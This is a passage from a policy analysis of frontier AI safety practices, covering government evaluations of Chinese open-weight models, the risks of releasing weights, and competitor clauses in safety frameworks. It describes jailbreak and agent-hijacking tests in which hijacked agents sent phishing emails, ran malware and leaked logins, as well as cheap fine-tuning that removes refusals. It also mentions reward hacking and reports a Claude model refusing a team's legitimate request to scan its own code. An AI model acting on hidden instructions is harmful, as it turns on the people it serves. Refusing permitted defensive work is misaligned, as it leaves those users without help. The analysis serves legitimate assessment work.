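**Moonshot** has gone further on one risk, hacking. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from both the text and the practice environments used in training, while keeping general coding skills. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Any resulting gap in the model's knowledge remains when someone downloads the weights, whereas a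 filter on Moonshot's servers would no longer apply. But hacking relies heavily on general coding skill, so only testing can establish how much the removal reduced the model's hacking ability. Moonshot's aim is also relative to other developers' models, so as those get better at hacking, it could release more dangerous weights and still meet the aim.

DeepSeek publishes detailed technical reports and does some safety work. The October 2026 issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* include an item on how DeepSeek limits reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on the measure of success without doing the task. This work is relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, but an assessor who looked only for a safety framework would miss it.

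Alibaba was one of the companies that contributed to version 2.0 of the state's framework, but has not published its own commitments based on that framework. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave both Alibaba and Z.ai an F for risk assessment and a C- for current harms, where Meta got a D-. One would expect this pattern from companies whose regulator focuses most on everyday content.

**MiniMax** has not published the framework it promised either. In October 2026, MiniMax and DeepSeek completed a state registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The registration shows that MiniMax has dealt with the export authorities, but it is weak evidence about biological or cyber risk unless the company discloses what the authorities examined.

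### What US government tests found

CAISI, a center within the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published evaluations devoted to models from three of the five companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It also compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with an Alibaba model in a test of censorship. CAISI can download open-weight models and run them itself, so it doesn't need the developer's cooperation to test them.

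| Model and date of test | Design | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, against four US models | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak; US models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 8 capability benchmarks and a censorship test | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Not tested |
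| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 9 benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months behind the US frontier | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Tests of ability, agent security and safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of 10 exploit-writing tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with the UK) | 41 exploit tasks and a simulated company network | Reached step 17 of 32 on average; leading US models reached 28.5 | Did not stop attempts at offensive work |

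The 2025 results for DeepSeek are the most damaging. CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

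R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most secure model by these measures. It was also the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, according to its later report on Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's combination of strict political control and almost no resistance to a standard jailbreak is the best evidence that China's content rules do not automatically produce safeguards against severe misuse.

By July 2026, the results were more mixed. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When it used an automated system to search for better attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American models.

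In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the request was worded. The model refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI wrote with a clearly malicious purpose, even with a public jailbreak. CAISI then gave it real flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Chrome, and told it to write working attacks. It did not refuse any of these 10 tasks. An attacker who asks for the work without stating a malicious purpose would probably get help.

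The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI measured how far such help might go in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit, running an attacker's own code on the target, in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. But in one attempt out of ten, it completed an entire attack on the simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was weakly defended, had a deliberate route in, and had nobody watching for intruders, so the result supports a claim about attacks on small, poorly protected companies, not on a well-run bank.

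The V4 Pro test is more useful for judging a company's claims than for judging its safeguards. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026), which had fixed its own benchmarks in advance, put the gap at eight months. On a private software test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but on a public science test the scores were 90% and 96%. Models can do better on public tests because developers may have trained them on similar questions, so an assessor should give the private test more weight. A developer's choice of safety tests deserves the same scrutiny, although overstating a model's general ability doesn't necessarily mean the developer is hiding a danger.

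### How far to trust the tests

CAISI's comparison of safeguards is uneven because it tested the American models through their developers' services, which add filters, but ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers without any. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also used locally run weights.

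Whether this is unfair depends on what the assessor wants to know. A hospital that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers will get the model without Z.ai's filters, so CAISI tested what the hospital would use. A company that buys access through Z.ai's service may get more protection than the tests measured. CAISI's results understate the danger from someone determined to do harm with downloaded weights, because CAISI left the models' built-in refusals in place and such a person could remove them.

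CAISI's biological test measured how often a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would score as badly as one that gives useful ones. The questions are private, for good reasons, so outsiders cannot rerun the test.

The evaluator also has an interest in the results. Announcing the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its published duties include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also faces pressure from Congress. In a report published in November by the House Homeland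 Security Committee (2026), committee chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment and call for an American alternative. They also argue that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, which may be true but is a claim that no ordinary evaluation could provide evidence against.

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the 2025 evaluation a political "hit piece" and objects that there is no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. The criticism of the framing is fair, since Lutnick's remarks read like an advertisement, but it does much less to undermine the measurements. A model can be easy to jailbreak without containing a backdoor, and anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and try to jailbreak them.

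Other testers have supported CAISI's findings on hacking ability. UK AISI separately found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, as CAISI had. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* put it in a similar range, and found that it solved nothing in two harder sets of tasks that require long chains of steps. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, including the hijacking results for GLM-5.2 and lower costs for DeepSeek V4 Pro on most benchmarks. So its numbers on cyber ability look reliable. Its results on biology and jailbreaks have less independent support, and an assessor who depends on them should commission a second test.

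The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed institute, tests Chinese models and released results for 15 of them in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low and nine medium, which leaves two above medium. But most of CAICT's published test results are anonymous, so a customer often can't tell which company has the problem. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT observes that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT has since widened its benchmark to include frontier risks.

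### What changed in autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counts 23 of the 40 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine.

Parts of the draft directly address a severe risk: they would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools that use AI to discover software vulnerabilities. EconoTimes reports that companies must register specified exports in advance until the final list takes effect. The state therefore sees some open releases before they happen, which the content rules for domestic services do not provide for.

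According to an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, the controls would cover transferring the technology or running it on servers overseas, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, even if the model is subject to the controls. That makes sense for keeping control of a valuable technology, but it leaves a large gap in protection against misuse, because an attacker can do a lot of damage through a programming interface.

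A different worry for customers that have built products on Chinese weights is that future versions may stop coming. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets the draft as showing that Beijing could stop the releases, not that it has decided to. This fits Chinese policy more generally. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that in a July speech President Xi both endorsed open source and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that the government may settle on different rules for different levels of risk.

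Two statements in November point towards stricter rules, though neither currently imposes a duty on developers. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the present rules mostly don't. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay may be a sign that loss of control is now an acceptable subject near the top of the party.

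### A gap in safety or a gap in disclosure

One reading of this evidence is that Chinese developers do less than American ones to prevent severe harm. The strongest evidence for it comes from tests of downloaded weights, which don't rely on what a company chooses to publish. In these tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted offensive cyber work when told to, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered many biological questions that American models refused.

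Chinese companies may instead do more than they disclose. State assessments and anonymous CAICT results may contain the information that an American company would put in a system card. Z.ai delayed a release over cyber risk, and Moonshot altered its training data, though neither had a framework that required this. Chinese companies may also stay silent because published evidence of a dangerous ability could be used by American politicians who already want to restrict their products.

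Both readings are partly right. The gap in safeguards built into the weights is mostly one of substance, though it varies by company and seems to have narrowed for some attacks between 2025 and 2026. For internal testing and the conditions for halting a release, outsiders can't tell how much is missing and how much is unpublished. This distinction matters because a large customer or a regulator may be able to obtain unpublished test results, but only if the developer ran the tests.

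An assessor can find out which it is by working through these steps:

1. **Identify the product.** Establish whether the user will rely on the developer's service or run the weights elsewhere, and which version. The developer's filters and China's service rules may apply only to the first.
2. **Ask for the state filings.** Request the registration, the security assessment and any CAICT results, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Check whether they mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control at all.
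3. **Look for outside tests of that exact version.** GLM-5.3 arrived less than two months after GLM-5.2, so a good report can be out of date almost as soon as it appears.
4. **Test the product as users will have it.** Include tasks that hide their purpose, because a model may refuse an openly malicious question and then do the same work when nobody states the motive.
5. **Ask about the last release decision.** Find out who could have stopped it, what result would have done so, and whether the company will put that condition in a contract.

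The second step will often fail because a developer may refuse to share its filings or Chinese law may prevent it from doing so. The assessor should then record the protection as unproven rather than absent, but set the price, the conditions of use or the limits on access as if the protection did not exist.

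## Judging the release of a model that cannot be recalled

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026, eleven days after warning that the model was very good at hacking. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, this was three days before the company's own deadline. Before the release, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, and Z.ai could still have extended the delay or cancelled the release. Axios reported that the company acknowledged on X that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

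A developer that is unsure about a model can keep it closed and publish the weights later, but it can't recall weights it has already published. An assessor should therefore concentrate on what the developer did before publication.

### What the developer gives up

Publishing the weights removes four kinds of control.

1. Filters and account bans stop applying, because they work only on the developer's servers.
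2. Refusals become optional, since further training can remove them. The chairmen behind the House Homeland Security Committee report of November 2026 put the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. Sometimes even that is unnecessary. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few hacking tasks until the testers simply asked again.
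3. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model. It cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an attack to a customer.
4. A faulty version stays in circulation. The developer can publish a corrected one, but each user decides whether to switch.

A released model can cause harm even without an attacker. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that further training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital that trains a model on its own records may therefore weaken the model's safeguards, and should test them again afterwards.

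It is less clear how many people could exploit a release. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models need so much hardware and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But if even one such group removes the safeguards, it can share the altered copy with others. The hardware barrier also falls with time. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less.

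Closed models share part of this weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training the finished model further) on ten examples through OpenAI's paid service, for less than $0.20. It concludes that restricting open weights does not address the real problem, which is fine-tuning. The experiment is a good reason to examine closed developers' fine-tuning services, but a weaker reason to treat the two kinds of release alike, because OpenAI can screen the examples, close the account or withdraw the service.

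### Judge the model that a hostile user could make

The usual evidence of safety is how often the released model refuses dangerous requests. For open weights, this measures the one version that a serious attacker won't use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, make this criticism of earlier open releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. An assessor should instead ask whether the developer took these steps:

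1. Describe the attacker, including skill, money and access to specialist data.
2. Remove the refusals and check that the model is still as capable as before.
3. Train the altered model for the harmful task and give it the tools an attacker would have.
4. Compare the result with a fixed threshold, and separately with models that anyone can already get.
5. Leave a margin for better attacks. The weights stay the same after release, but the software and techniques around them improve.
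6. Name, before the results arrive, the person who can stop the release and the result that would stop it.

The test fails if the imagined attacker is too weak, or if the developer makes only the second comparison in step 4. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take everyone past a dangerous threshold.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

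OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first asked whether an adversary could train gpt-oss-120b to reach OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

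Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training system. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability.

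For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols that another model had inserted errors into. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

| Area | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better than OpenAI's o3 on one test, worse on the others; still below human experts at finding errors in protocols |
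| Biology, four tests with the nonprofit SecureBio | About level with o3; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Hacking challenges | Below o3 at every level tested; the extra training made little difference |
| Simulated networks | No successes without hints, for gpt-oss or for o3 |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was below High because the company had already placed o3 below High. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

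This is still the best published example of the test. The attacker was strong, an outside group ran some of the evaluations, and the researchers listed possible flaws in their own work. Some of these flaws would overstate the added risk. For instance, they didn't give the rival open models the same misuse training, so gpt-oss probably added even less to what was already available than they measured.

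Other considerations make the release look riskier. The researchers used fairly simple tools and did not try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. The model may also have been only slightly below OpenAI's High threshold for biology, since OpenAI was by then treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

Eleven months after the hacking result, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten when the British and American institutes tested it. The networks were different, so the two results don't measure progress precisely, but a developer clearly couldn't rely on the 2025 finding for a 2026 model. Wallace and colleagues had anticipated this, writing that even small open models might reach High if progress continued and that safe releases would then probably need new methods.

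### Safeguards that survive a download

Most attempts to make refusals permanent have worked poorly. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that no defence it evaluated fully protected the model, and recommends removing the harmful knowledge itself.

The obvious way to do that is to leave the knowledge out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch, without documents relevant to biological weapons. The models scored close to chance on questions about the subject and lost little general knowledge. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of material they had left out. The models' scores rose but stayed well below those of a model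 trained on unfiltered data.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as one trained without that reduction. One likely reason is that the remaining data still contained plenty to learn from. An assessor who reads that a developer "filtered" its data should ask how much was left.

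Two newer methods try to do better:

- Filtering can work on individual tokens. Whole documents often mix dangerous and useful passages, so deleting them wastes good data. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones.
- Developers can also train against the unwanted knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training with steps that made the model worse at medical text, which stood in for dangerous material. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the ability as after filtering alone.

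These are real gains, but twenty times a small cost can still be small. The models tested are also tiny by current standards. Z.ai has released a model with a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in these experiments, and nobody has shown that the results hold at that size.

Search tools can also weaken the protection that comes from filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a model with a browser can look for that information itself. Filtering probably helps most where the missing knowledge is specialised and hard to find. It should help much less with hacking, which depends on general coding skill.

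Developers of biological models, which work with proteins or genomes instead of text, already rely on filtering their training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's left out many viral proteins. Yet *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), published in October, says that no one had previously tested whether such models resist retraining, so developers released them before researchers had measured the safeguard.

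### How developers decide

| Developer | Published rule or aim | Known step before a release | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thresholds in its Preparedness Framework | Misuse training of gpt-oss | Will it repeat the test for every open model? |
| Meta | Withhold a model at its high risk level (2025 framework) | Refusal tests of the released Llama 3 | Does it now test altered versions? |
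| Mistral | No safety framework, despite its promise in Seoul | No published test to compare with OpenAI's | Who can stop a release, and on what evidence? |
| Z.ai | Framework with Concordia AI, November 2026 | Short delay and partner access for GLM-5.3 | Must the next model pass the framework? |
| Moonshot | Not to extend the frontier of hacking ability | Removal of hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro | How much ability can an attacker restore? |
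| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No safety framework | State registration, for DeepSeek | Can a customer see any severe-risk tests? |

Z.ai's position has changed the most. It had no framework in July 2026, but by November it had helped write one specifically for open weights. Tse and colleagues, including three Z.ai staff, argue that developers should set the warning levels lower for open models because no later control can make up for a mistake. They also want developers to consider who might misuse a model, where people will run it and how well society could cope.

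They leave out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is debatable, because a company can switch off a closed model that starts to misbehave, while an open one may be running on thousands of computers that nobody has listed.

Z.ai published this framework three months after it released GLM-5.3, and outsiders have since tested that model's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but anyone can repeat their test of GLM-5.3 because its weights are public. They also compared a downloadable model with a service that has filters. Still, Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights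 to strengthen its controls, and the result suggests that the delay achieved little against a determined attacker.

A community project with no company behind it can make fewer promises. It usually can't afford a million-dollar misuse test, and it has no customer accounts to monitor. But it controls everything before publication. It can exclude dangerous data, publish the filter, let outsiders attack an early version and state which result would cancel the release. *Deep Ignorance*, a study carried out with the help of EleutherAI, a research group outside the large companies, shows that filtering is practical for such projects, at least for small models.

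Many community models are altered copies of a company's model, including "uncensored" versions whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. There may be nobody who can be held to a promise about these copies. The assessor therefore has to ask whether the company that released the original expected them, because it was the last party able to prevent them.

### What openness is good for

Open releases have benefits as well as risks, and an assessor who counts only the risks will reject all of them, including those that should go ahead. Researchers outside the company can check its claims and study the model's internal workings, and some of this work is impossible through a paid service. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. The permanence that makes misuse hard to stop also protects users, because the supplier cannot change or discontinue the model they rely on.

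Open-weight models can be much cheaper to use, for attackers as well as for other users. UK AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed at a similar level, cost $0.28.

Defenders also have a reason to want open models, because closed ones sometimes refuse to help them. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for this reason while investigating a break-in. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar case, in which Claude Fable 5 flagged a software team's request to scan its own program for security flaws. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

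Closed developers also have a commercial interest in the argument against open models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with strong hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A July commentary in Lawfare cites a single unnamed source who claims that leading AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration for a ban on open weights every three to five months. Brockman's warning may still be right, but an assessor should look for evidence from people who don't sell closed models.

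Evidence of actual harm is mixed so far. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That is some comfort, though six weeks is a short time and attacks with a private copy are hard to trace. The House chairmen cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly carried out with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

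### American companies and Chinese models

The chairmen's report, published on 20 November 2026, is mostly about American dependence on Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen found that American businesses already use these models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so a regulator who looked at spending would miss almost all of this use.

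The chairmen call for an American alternative and also want the country to track which models companies are running. None of the three companies they examined immediately responded to Smalley's questions for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). In August, before the report existed, Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who considered the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

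Some of the report's evidence makes the problem look more manageable. The committees accept that user data is much less likely to reach China if a company runs the models on American servers. The report illustrates dependence with DoorDash's estimate that a replacement could take six months, but that estimate applied to one model inside a larger system. A large customer can limit the risk of dependence by recording where it uses each model and occasionally testing a substitute. These precautions don't prevent misuse by other people, who will have access to the weights whether or not Airbnb uses them.

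### How long a closed developer's restriction lasts

When a closed developer limits access to a dangerous ability, the ability stays scarce only until an open model has it too. Estimates of how long that takes vary with what the tester measures.

| Tester and date | What it measured | Open model | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
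| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so the gap has shrunk by its tests. The House chairmen go further and say that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's latest figure doesn't support this for hacking in general, but their claim has better support for one important skill, building complete working attacks. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

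Mythos is a good case for judging what restricting access to a model achieves. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave access only to trusted defenders. GLM-5.3's weights were public by late August, so the defenders' head start in finding vulnerabilities lasted less than five months. Fasano and colleagues say the defenders used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

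Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build attacks that worked after a single click. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A regulator or insurer who wants to know whether a five-month head start is enough should therefore ask how quickly the organisations it is responsible for install updates.

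## Testing a rule that depends on what rivals do

After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, every American developer had a rival whose model was good at hacking and whose safeguards were easy to get around. A developer whose framework has a competitor clause can treat such a release as a reason to weaken the safeguards on its own models. The rationale is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from another.

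Sometimes that is true, but a developer that relies on it is making a claim about another developer's model, usually with little information and a commercial reason to believe the claim. An assessor has to know what each clause permits and what the developer would need to show before using it.

### What the developers have allowed themselves

OpenAI had no competitor clause in its first framework, from 2023. It added one in April 2025, which applies when another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical ability in a tracked area without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

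1. It can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

This is the most carefully written of the clauses that permit weaker safeguards. Outsiders would learn that OpenAI had used it, and OpenAI could not weaken its safeguards all the way to its rival's level. However, one careless developer is enough to trigger the clause, so the minimum OpenAI must keep is only slightly above the safeguards of the least careful company with a capable model. OpenAI also doesn't promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

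Rivals can also affect OpenAI's release decisions less visibly, through the Safety Advisory Group. When the group judges whether the safeguards for a release are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's planned safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause or announcing anything. An assessor should ask how much weight the group gave this factor in a particular decision.

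The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses to comply with California's law, has no competitor clause. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, though OpenAI decides what is acceptable. That commitment would still apply if OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the other framework.

Williams and colleagues trace how Google DeepMind narrowed its clause during 2025. In February, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That condition covered almost everything and required no evidence about any particular rival. Google DeepMind removed the sentence in September but kept the option of adjusting its security levels when a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It also kept a warning that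 some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

The narrower clause is easier to defend because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. An assessor should check whether the April 2026 version keeps the narrower wording.

Anthropic's clause began as an exception for emergencies. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

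The October 2024 version required much less. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be "small". If it did lower them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more careful than the rival.

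Meta, Microsoft and Amazon set thresholds that depend on what other models or tools can do. Read literally, Meta's "uniquely enable" test means that if two companies each release a model that could enable the same attack, neither model reaches the critical level. Microsoft measures how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and existing tools, which may include other companies' models. Under clauses like these, a rival's release can change what counts as dangerous, and the developer doesn't have to announce that its standard has been lowered.

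Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability works in a similar way.

The law does not settle whether such comparisons are acceptable. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice appears to let developers compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to secure their weights, but it is less clear whether they may do the same when choosing safeguards against other harms.

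### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February it published version 3.0 of the framework without that commitment.

Anthropic argued that developers face a collective action problem, in which no company can secure a good outcome alone because the total risk depends on all of them. If one paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This could make the world more dangerous. In the same passage, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but said it was likely enough to prepare for. The July version still contains that sentence.

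In its announcement, Anthropic also gave three reasons from experience:

- **Unclear test results.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left it unable to show that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. This gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
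- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.
- **Requirements beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND describes a security standard, SL5, for stopping the most capable state attackers. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

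The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund list this among the company's justifications.

The rewrite left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place but weakened its promises about future ones. SL4, a lower RAND standard that would protect weights from theft by states, became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also stopped promising that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

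Williams and Freund point out that the starting position also reversed. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will go further if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The old and new policies could in principle lead to the same safeguards, but the starting position matters a great deal when nobody can tell how careful the rivals are.

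### The debate over the pledge

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He argued that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

He is right about the text, but the exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic described the whole policy in terms of the pledge. Williams and Freund say that the company failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding, and that some people now trust its other commitments less.

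Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and told readers to plan accordingly.

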